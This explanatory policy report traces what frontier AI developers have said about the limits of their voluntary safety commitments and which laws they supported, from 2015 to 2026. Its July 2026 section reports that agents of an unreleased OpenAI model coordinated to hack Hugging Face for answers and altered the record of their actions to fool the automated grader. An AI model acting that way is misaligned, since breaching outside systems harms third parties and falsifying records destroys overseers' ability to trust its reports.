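# What AI developers have said about the limits of their own voluntary safety commitments, and which laws they then supported

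## What are voluntary safety commitments, and what counts as admitting that they fall short?

The few companies that train the most capable AI models are known in AI policy as frontier developers. The most relevant here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Since 2023 these companies have made voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises that no law required them to keep. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft and, in extreme cases, stop building them. Over the same period, several of the companies' leaders have said that such promises are not enough and have asked governments for binding rules, meaning legal requirements with an enforcer and a penalty, or with a power to stop a model's training or release.

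Whether a company has admitted that its voluntary commitments fall short is a separate question from whether it then backed the laws that legislators wrote. A chief executive does not, by welcoming regulation, concede that the company's own promises are weak or endorse any bill.

### What the companies mean by "catastrophic"

Most of these promises by frontier developers cover a narrow class of harm that doesn't include biased hiring software or fake photographs. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has the most usable definition. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, it covers foreseeable situations in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The dangers it lists are expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries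 out on its own; and a model's escape from the control of its developers or users, usually called "loss of control".

Other legislators have set similar thresholds. The think tank CSIS compared six state bills with international rules in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that the current American bills all use thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage. All of them cover weapons and cyberattacks, and most cover loss of control. The European Union's rules also cover disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

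Cyberattack is the risk that has already led to real incidents. *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi, Scott Singer and others wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in 2026, notes that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was dealing in August 2026 with the aftermath of one of its unreleased models breaching Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

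### Joint pledges

One of the two forms of voluntary commitment is the joint pledge, a text that several companies agree to, usually with a government as host.

The White House announced the first important set of voluntary safety commitments in July 2023. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the seven companies that made them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. The companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find faults (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward people who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on what each model can and cannot do, fund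 research on social risks, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to ones more powerful than any then on the market. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

A company could test a model, find something alarming, publish the finding and release the model anyway without breaking any of those eight commitments.

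The pledge that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies agreed to it on the first day, including all six named above, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). More joined later, and CSIS counts twenty signatories. The text, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to say what it will do as a model approaches them. If nothing can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model "at all".

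That is a real stopping rule, on paper. The companies define the thresholds themselves, though, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and the same text allows their approaches to "evolve" so long as they explain the change in public. A company that reached a threshold could therefore move it, give its reasons, and still be within the pledge. (A third joint pledge, the White House Accord of September 2026, is voluntary too.)

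### Safety frameworks, and what happens when a company changes one

Each company that signed in Seoul also promised to publish a safety framework, the other form of voluntary commitment. A safety framework is a company's written policy linking levels of model capability to the safeguards it says it will apply. Anthropic already had its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, and OpenAI had its Preparedness Framework, from December of that year.

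*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties OpenAI's safety commitments to what its models can do. OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open new ones. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

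In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the upper threshold for the first time. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, saying that with the right tools, Astra can find previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on many well-defended systems, without a human directing it from one stage to the next.

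So the framework changed what OpenAI did. But OpenAI ran the evaluations behind the decision, a group of its own staff reviews the safeguards, and its leadership makes the final decision. The company said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test Astra before release, which was also its own choice.

OpenAI also decides what the framework contains. In April 2025 it removed persuasion, the risk that a model manipulates people's opinions, from the framework and left it to other company policies. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the whole document, much of which dated from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal. Anthropic had rewritten its own in February. Neither company needed a regulator's consent under American law, because a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment.

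Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework every year and to report critical safety incidents to the state. A company that fails to keep to its own framework can face financial penalties, according to La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic*. Having a framework is no longer voluntary for these companies, but most of what goes into it still is, and they can change it the next year. Ziosi describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. A vague framework is harder to break than a precise one, which is presumably why Ziosi lists the level of detail among the choices that California still has to make.

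New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the same pattern, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Such transparency laws require developers to publish safety information and report incidents, but don't give anyone the power to block a model. California may go further. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state recommended legislation with safety standards and continuing oversight of developers. The federal executive order of June 2026 on government testing before release, however, made participation voluntary for companies, according to CSIS.

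### What counts as an admission

In this report, an admission is a statement by a company or one of its leaders that voluntary measures are not enough. General praise for regulation or for the pledges does not qualify. Several of the quotations that the UK government collected in Seoul come close to admissions but don't qualify. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic called the commitments an important step forward, and Anna Makanju of OpenAI used almost the same words. A step forward does imply further steps, but neither of them said that the pledge fell short. Christina Montgomery of IBM said that effective regulation together with corporate accountability would let society benefit from AI. Her statement doesn't count either, because she praised regulation without conceding any shortcoming in the pledge she was endorsing.

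Among the statements that do count, some concede much more than others. It is worth separating three strengths.

**Strength 1 is the admission that voluntary measures are a first step.** In the 2023 White House pledge, the companies say they intend the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The blunter phrase "only a first step" is in the same document, but the government wrote it. At Seoul, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the commitments help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Because he was an adviser and not an executive, his words commit the company to little. An admission of this strength concedes little, because it is compatible with every company keeping every promise it has made. It implies that law should come eventually, but leaves open when, and what would go wrong in the meantime.

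**Strength 2: competition would make us, or others, weaken them.** In its April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. These are serious conditions, and OpenAI did not present the clause as an admission that its commitments fall short. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions, and the clause makes the strength of its safeguards depend partly on the conduct of its least careful rival. That is hard to reconcile with the view that each company's framework is enough by itself.

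Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, revived the idea in a more open form at the start of December 2026. They proposed common standards, partly so that developers who put safety first do not lose out to those who don't, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

**Strength 3: no one should rely on our word.** At this strength, a company admits that its promises are inadequate whatever its rivals do, because outsiders cannot tell whether it is keeping them. Such statements are rare. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) comes close. In it, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote on 9 September that AI-accelerated development of AI "demands more than voluntary commitments". He also wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", and that democratically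 accountable standards and independent verification should replace this private governance. But the same post assures readers that OpenAI will slow or stop development when the risk is unacceptable, as its Preparedness Framework requires, so he still asks them to take the company's word on that. The full-strength version comes from a legislator, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's 2026 laws on AI auditors. She said that the public cannot expect industry to "grade its own homework", as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. Her statement would be an admission of strength 3 if a company's chief executive had made it, but she was arguing for her own bill.

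The different strengths of admission call for different remedies. Someone who believes only the first can wait for a law. If competition is the problem, the remedy has to bind rivals too, by statute or by an agreement they cannot easily leave. If trust is the problem, even a company with no competitors would need an outside inspector.

### What counts as a call for rules

A company can call for rules without admitting that its voluntary commitments fall short, or do the reverse. Montgomery made a mild call for rules and admitted nothing. In December, Altman and Brockman conceded that competition puts pressure on developers, but they left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

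Companies call for regulation at three levels. The lowest is a general wish for regulation, which requires nothing of the company and doesn't rule out any policy. The next is a detailed proposal that specifies who would have to do what. OpenAI's Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI proposes common testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own more capable successors). Anthropic has published a Frontier Model Transparency Framework, which it offered to legislators at state, federal or international level. Others can judge a company by its proposal, as CSIS does with Anthropic's. CSIS places the framework among the lightest of the nine it compared, and finds it surprising that this was the only one without measures to secure models against theft.

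The highest level is support for a named bill, which has a fixed text and a date and may not pass. A company may want regulation in principle but dislike every actual bill, for good reasons or bad, and only its positions on those bills will reveal this.

Lehane's post includes all three levels. He asks for mandatory national rules, points to the Blueprint, and endorses four California bills: SB 813 on independent assessment of AI risks, AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors, SB 1119 on chatbots and children, and AB 1864 on screening orders for synthetic genes. Governor Gavin Newsom later signed SB 813 and AB 1405, CBS News reports.

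Even at this level, the significance of an endorsement depends on whom the bill binds and when the endorsement comes. The duties in AB 1864 fall on companies that make genes or gene-synthesis machines, so OpenAI gave up little by supporting it. All four bills had passed the legislature before the post appeared, and Lehane says that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them and changed its mind after the recent jump in capabilities. He also says that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, but he gives no dates, so it is unclear whether that support came early enough to help pass them. Anthropic published its endorsement of SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it, while the outcome was still open. But SB 53 is a transparency law, under which no one can stop a model.

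## What did the companies' leaders concede, and ask for, before 2026?

Some current leaders of frontier developers called for regulation years before any safety framework existed, and they asked for much more than a transparency law.

### 2015 to 2018: before there were frameworks

In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and wrote two blog posts about what he called superhuman machine intelligence. In the first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he described its development as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The second was about what to do about it, and Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates it to the first week of March.

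Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 2* that the US and all other governments should regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. A regulator would search worldwide for groups that seemed to be training such a system or getting help from one. Companies would periodically show the regulator what their systems could do, without having to explain how they had built them. Past a certain point in development, the law could require developers to work only on computers with no network connection, have a human approve each round of a program's self-improvement, and let third parties review parts of the code. Governments would fund the groups that complied. Altman wanted a new agency to do all this because he thought Washington had lost the technology industry's trust.

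He thought the safeguards might prevent accidents but not deliberate misuse, because people would always be the weak link. He had more faith in the law's effect on funding, because most venture investors and large companies don't want to break major laws, and he thought a well-funded group was more likely to invent the technology than "a lone wolf in a garage". He dismissed the objection, which he made himself ten years later, that regulation would slow America down and let somebody else get there first. He thought "a little bit of regulation" was unlikely to cancel out American companies' head start.

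The 2015 posts are a call for binding rules and not an admission. No developer had yet made a safety commitment that Altman could have found wanting. (Among the people he thanked for reading drafts was Dario Amodei, "especially Dario", who now runs Anthropic.)

Elon Musk came closer to an admission two years later. On 15 July 2017 Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and an early backer of OpenAI, told a meeting of US governors in Rhode Island that AI was a rare case in which regulation had to come before the harm. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) quotes him as saying that regulators would have to make "all the teams in the game" pause and check that their work was safe, because otherwise shareholders would ask each company why it wasn't developing AI faster when its competitor was. In the same session he said more bluntly that if you don't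 race and your competitors do, "they will crush you" (Vision Systems Design, *Artificial intelligence a risk to human civilization, says Elon Musk*, 2017).

This is the reasoning behind an admission of strength 2, the one about competition. But Musk was talking about companies in general and had no commitments of his own to criticize, since he founded xAI only in 2023. He was also vague about the remedy. According to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*, he wanted government to start by gaining "insight" into the state of research, and he told Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada that he was against overregulation. Some governors doubted that it was wise to regulate a technology still in development. KQED also cites critics who thought Musk was mainly promoting his brand.

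OpenAI wrote the same worry into its own rules in 2018. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, testified for OpenAI to a House committee on 18 April and attached the company's Charter, which he said it had recently published (Clark, 2018). In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it feared the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

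So OpenAI identified the race as the danger, but its remedy was another voluntary commitment, and the Charter mentions no law. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to building AGI. The promise also applies only if one trustworthy project has pulled ahead, so it wouldn't help if several companies were level and none trusted the others. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge" to have any effect on how AGI turned out, because advocacy alone wouldn't be enough.

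### 2023: Altman asks the Senate for a licence

By the spring of 2023, ChatGPT had made AI a political subject. In March, Musk signed an open letter that asked all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. In July, Musk announced xAI, his own frontier developer.

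Altman testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), is the best single source for what a developer was willing to ask for at the time. In his opening statement, he said that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical" as models grow more powerful, and suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming before the committee to "plead with us to regulate them".

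Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms, and Altman proposed three. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Models would have to meet the agency's safety standards by passing specific tests before release, such as whether they can copy themselves and escape onto other computers. Independent experts from outside both the company and the agency would audit whether a model met the standards. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the agency should be able to put a developer out of business by revoking its licence, Altman replied, "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do."

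That is a binding rule by any definition, and OpenAI could not have loosened it by rewriting a document of its own.

He was less definite about which models the rule would cover. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easy way to draw the line was by the computing power used in training, with a threshold that would move as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a line based on what a model can do, though that is harder to measure. Asked for examples, he suggested off the cuff a model that can persuade or manipulate people and a model that can help create novel biological agents. OpenAI later dropped the persuasion and manipulation criterion from its own safety framework. The licensing regime would exempt smaller companies, open-source projects and academic researchers.

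Senator Mazie Hirono said that she couldn't envision a licensing scheme for a technology so vast, and pointed out that a rule requiring labels on generated images wouldn't need one. Altman agreed that licences were unnecessary for what models could then do. He said they would be needed "as we head towards artificial general intelligence", and that getting there might take a long time.

For international oversight, he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model. He acknowledged that calling for an AI equivalent sounded naive. But he thought the United States could set standards that other countries would have to work with, because few companies can make the necessary chips and the United States has power over them.

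Altman still conceded very little about OpenAI. He told the senators that it had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and that he was proud of the progress. He described releasing weak models early as a safety measure, since it gives institutions time to work out what rules they need. He argued for a licence on the grounds that the technology would become very powerful, and never suggested that his company might cut corners or that the public had no way to check. On the scale used here, that is an admission of strength 1, though the licence was the strongest rule that any developer has proposed to a legislature. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, made the case for distrust. He said that the companies' preferred plan "boils down to 'Trust us'", and asked why anyone should. He pointed out that OpenAI had begun with a promise to work "unconstrained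 by a need to generate financial return", and seven years later was largely beholden to Microsoft. The independent audits Altman proposed would partly address that complaint, but he didn't present them as an answer to it.

One exchange suggests that Altman had also become more guarded. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman replied by talking about jobs. Marcus then said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman hadn't said what was. When pressed, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong it could "go quite wrong". That is a serious statement from a chief executive, but it is milder than what he wrote on his blog before he had a company to defend.

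Christina Montgomery of IBM took the opposite view on the main question. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as elections, rather than for the technology itself. When Graham asked whether there should be an agency to regulate it, she answered, "I don't think so." She argued that existing regulators could act sooner and that waiting for a new agency would delay rules on present harms. She was more open to licences, saying "some of them, potentially, yes". Under IBM's approach, a frontier developer could have trained and released any model it liked, and the law would have applied only once somebody put the model to a risky use.

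Altman (2023) was more lawyerly in *Questions for the Record*, his follow-up answers dated 22 June. When Kennedy asked what Congress should consider in writing AI legislation, Altman began with the "wide range of existing laws" that already applied to OpenAI's products, and said the company looked forward to helping develop "a balanced approach".

### "Governance of superintelligence"

Within a week of the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a more radical proposal, *Governance of superintelligence*, on OpenAI's website. It concerned systems much more capable than AGI. The three thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

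They asked for two kinds of control. The first was some coordination among the leading developers. Governments could set up a joint project for them to join, or the developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. The second was an international authority like the IAEA for any effort above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deploys a model. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find the projects it had to inspect.

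A cap on yearly progress makes sense only to someone who thinks that companies left alone would go too fast. The post therefore implies the admission of strength 2, but it never says that OpenAI would be one of those companies. It does say that individual developers should be held to "an extremely high standard of acting responsibly". It also suggests that companies could start by voluntarily doing some of what such an agency might one day require, and that individual countries could then make those things law. Voluntary commitments would thus be early versions of legal duties, which is close to what Anthropic would say about its own policy that autumn.

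*Open AI's Statement on the Governance of Superintelligence* (2023) also reprints the explanation OpenAI's leaders gave for why the company didn't simply stop. They said that the benefits are too large, the cost of building such systems falls every year, and more and more groups are trying. Stopping would need "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might not work. This is an argument against a worldwide ban and, less strongly, against a worldwide limit, because the inspectors they had just proposed would also need to find every large project on earth.

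### Microsoft, Anthropic and Google in the same year

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published its own plan, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, on 25 May 2023. It proposed that a new agency license the most capable models and the data centres that run them, and that the law require emergency brakes on AI systems that control infrastructure such as electricity grids. Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote in the foreword that guardrails should not be left to technology companies alone, an admission of strength 1. Smith argued for licences again on 12 September, before the same Senate subcommittee. He welcomed the outline of a law that Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had just released, under which an independent body would issue the licences.

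Amodei testified to the subcommittee on 25 July 2023, four days after the White House pledge. He was more specific than Altman about the danger, warning that within two or three years AI systems might be able to supply the missing steps that keep most people from making a biological weapon. He asked for a rule nearly as strong as Altman's, under which new models would have to pass a "rigorous battery of safety tests" before the public could use them. Third parties and government national security experts would be among the testers. He also wanted better security along the AI supply chain, from chips to finished models, and more money for the science of measuring what models can do. Like Altman, he based his case on what the technology could do, not on any unreliability in his own company's promises.

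In remarks prepared for the November AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, Amodei said that safety policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He added that Anthropic's version was a first attempt and almost certainly had faults. This admission is again only of strength 1, but it is more useful than the others of that year because it is about one of the company's own documents. It also left Anthropic free to defend the policy while calling it insufficient.

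Google's leaders were the least forthcoming of this group. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, wrote in the *Financial Times* in January 2020 that AI was too important not to regulate. This was a very general call for rules, and it didn't concede that Google's own promises might fall short. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, joined Altman and Amodei in signing a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories didn't ask for any particular rule.

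### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook (now Meta), criticized Musk's 2017 warning to the governors, as Fortune (2017) reported. In a live video that July, he called people who talk up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". He said AI would save lives by diagnosing disease and preventing car crashes, and that anyone arguing to slow it down was arguing against that.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argued that existing systems were nowhere near dangerous intelligence, that governments should regulate products and leave research alone, and that the developers asking for licences wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that would shut out smaller competitors. His complaint about regulatory capture had some basis in what Altman had told the Senate. When Senator Cory Booker asked about the concentration of the industry, Altman said he saw "benefits and danger"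 in it. One benefit, he said, was that a regulator would have fewer companies to watch at the leading edge.

In a July 2024 letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued that models whose weights anyone can download are safer than closed ones because many outsiders can examine them, and that wide access stops a few companies from holding all the power. This approach is an alternative to both voluntary frameworks and licensing because it relies on outsiders to find faults. It is weak against the catastrophic risks that concern the other developers because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. A year later, Zuckerberg conceded that what he called personal superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He left that judgement to Meta and asked for no law.

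Meta had signed the White House and Seoul pledges by the time of these last two texts, but none of the statements by Zuckerberg or LeCun counts as an admission.

### 2024 and 2025: Anthropic admits more and asks for less

In *The Case for Targeted Regulation*, published on 31 October 2024, Anthropic wrote that governments had about eighteen months to act before the chance to prevent the worst risks began to close. It also wrote that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether a developer was following a safety framework like Anthropic's, or what the developer's tests had found. Before 2026, no other developer had conceded as much about commitments like its own in an official document.

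Anthropic requested a narrower rule than the one Amodei had described to the Senate fifteen months earlier. It wanted a law requiring developers to publish frameworks like the Responsible Scaling Policy along with their risk evaluations, some way to check that those statements were true, and incentives to write good frameworks. Its central request was no longer for tests, involving government experts, that a model must pass before release. Anthropic argued that clumsy rules would do lasting damage to the cause by leading people to associate preventing catastrophe with pointless paperwork. That worry is reasonable, but Anthropic was also admitting that outsiders could not check its promises, and the law it asked for would mostly let them check while leaving the company to decide what to promise.

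### May 2025: Altman comes back to the Senate

Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, describes the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential, and concerned above all with beating China. Asked how much it would hurt the effort to win that race if America followed the EU and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process" (Coconote transcript), Altman replied that it "would be disastrous".

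Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) contrasted this with his support for licensing two years earlier. In Altman's defence, the question was loaded, since few people would support a process described as heavy-handed. Licensing a company is also not quite the same as government approval of each model, but in 2023 he had asked for "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed", administered under an agency with the power to withdraw a licence, which is prior approval.

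He did not offer a lighter rule in its place either. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), he asked for chips, energy and data centres ("Infrastructure is destiny") but not for any regulation of AI models. On safety, he offered the company's voluntary measures as the assurance, telling the committee that OpenAI tests its models "relentlessly" for faults and leads the industry in transparency. In questioning, he was unenthusiastic even about standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that doesn't license anyone. "I don't think we need it," he said, according to Tech Policy Press, though he allowed that it could be helpful. He did say he favoured "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

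The timing makes the change harder to explain. In 2015 Altman thought that superhuman machine intelligence was probably decades away and wanted an agency anyway. In 2023 he told Hirono that licensing would become necessary as AGI came closer. In 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. He therefore stopped recommending licences when, by his own account, the period for which he had recommended them had begun.

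The reason Altman gave was American leadership over China, which he had already considered in earlier discussions of regulation. In 2015 he thought America's lead was large enough to absorb some regulation, and in 2023, when Graham insisted that no scheme would work without dealing with China, Altman answered that the controls would need "global effect". If he had come to believe that the lead was now too small to risk, his change of mind would be consistent, but his testimony doesn't compare the lead with what it had been. Observers pointed to politics. Tech Brew noted that a different party was in power, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, observed that the Senate's discussion had moved from reining AI in to building it out.

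Brad Smith testified alongside Altman that day. In 2023 he had asked the Senate to require licences. He now said the number one factor in the race was whose technology "is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world".

### Amodei in late 2025

Amodei moved the other way, at least in what he conceded. In June 2025, in a *New York Times* essay against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, he wrote that companies' incentives to be open about their models might change as the models became more powerful. This is an admission of strength 2. He also said that leading developers, including his own, were already publishing a good deal, and he wanted a federal transparency standard that would require them to continue.

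In November, on CBS's *60 Minutes*, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman to make decisions of this size. Amodei said no one had. He was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies", and this was one reason he had always argued for regulation.

None of the three strengths quite covers this remark. Amodei was objecting to who made the decision, whereas the usual complaint about voluntary commitments is that companies will break them, or that nobody can tell whether they have. His discomfort would remain even if every developer kept every promise and could prove it. A transparency law wouldn't resolve it, since the company would still choose its own thresholds. Resolving it would require someone outside the companies with the authority to decide, which Altman had asked for in 2023 and Amodei, in a different form, two months after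 him. On *60 Minutes* Amodei asked only for "responsible and thoughtful regulation".

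## What did they concede, and ask for, in 2026?

In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. He argued that the commercial race would make it ever harder for companies to deal with the worst risks, and that only legislation could correct this. He thought the legislation should begin with disclosure, which had been Anthropic's position since 2024, but by June he had changed his mind.

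### June: Anthropic asks for more than transparency

On 10 June, Amodei and Anthropic each published a text titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei used his to explain why he now wanted more, and Anthropic's shorter page outlines a law.

Amodei gave two reasons for having asked only for transparency laws until then. First, few policymakers saw a case for strict rules, because AI resembled the latest consumer app to anyone who looked only at what it could do in 2023 or 2024. Second, nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, although Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act on its own in ways that threatened humanity. A law written too early could have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks. A transparency law would meanwhile produce evidence that legislators could use to write a precise law later.

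If ignorance was the obstacle, transparency was the right policy for its time, but if politics was, Anthropic had been asking for less than it thought necessary. Amodei's summary of those years, which covers export controls and data collection as well as transparency laws, suggests that politics was the greater obstacle: "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible."

Amodei said the evidence had now changed, above all on cyberattacks. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of serious software vulnerabilities that year, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Amodei took this as proof that AI models had become tools of national strategic importance. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from models acting on their own might not be far behind. The vulnerability finding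 comes from the company that built the model, and Amodei presented the biological and autonomy risks as forecasts.

Amodei modelled the new law on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. Developers would have to let a qualified third party test their most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If the assessment showed an unacceptable risk, the government could "block or deter" the model's deployment. He wanted this power confined to the four risks and protected against political favouritism. Companies would also have to report safety incidents promptly and keep their model weights secure.

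This is close to the licence Altman described to the Senate in 2023, and even closer to the tests Amodei asked for two months later. Anthropic also proposed penalties that depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. The word "deter" allows for a weaker law, though, and Anthropic suggested that policymakers could begin with lighter rules. A law that only deterred dangerous releases would punish a company after the release, when the model might already have done harm.

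Anthropic was also unusually specific about which developers the rules should cover. A company would have to have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of the computing used in training). It would also have to either earn more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The rules would therefore exempt a university that trained a very large model and a rich company that trained only small ones. The spending test would cover a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing.

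The proposal had a gap. The government's new power applied to deployment, and Amodei wrote about blocking or reversing a model's release. But a developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and automated research was one of the four risks on Anthropic's list.

He thought the aviation model might not last. He wrote that the most powerful systems might come to resemble weaponizable nuclear materials more than airliners, and that governments might then need harsher measures. He declined to propose those measures yet, because even the ones he was now suggesting had been hard to target in 2024.

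### July: an attack and a petition

In July, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI. Such a body can write good tests, but only a law or a contract can require anyone to take them.

The incident that leaders would cite most often that autumn happened the same month. According to *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative that is hostile to Amodei, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws when its agents began communicating with one another and together hacked Hugging Face, where they expected to find some of the answers. They then tried to trick the automated grader by altering the record of what they had done.

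Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called a security breach the first he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. On a podcast he said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", to give society time to harden itself against new capabilities. Fourteen months earlier he had told the Senate that he wanted regulation "that does not slow us down". The podcast remark was about speed, and in it he did not endorse a law or concede that OpenAI's own safeguards had been inadequate.

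Some of his employees were less guarded and had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. One of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down". Employees don't speak for their company, so their signatures are not admissions in the sense used here. Companies endorsed the petition too, but that doesn't oblige them to do anything. The petition's main effect on the leaders was probably to give them a phrase. Amodei used its name in his own plan in September and linked to its website.

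### 9 September: OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory rules

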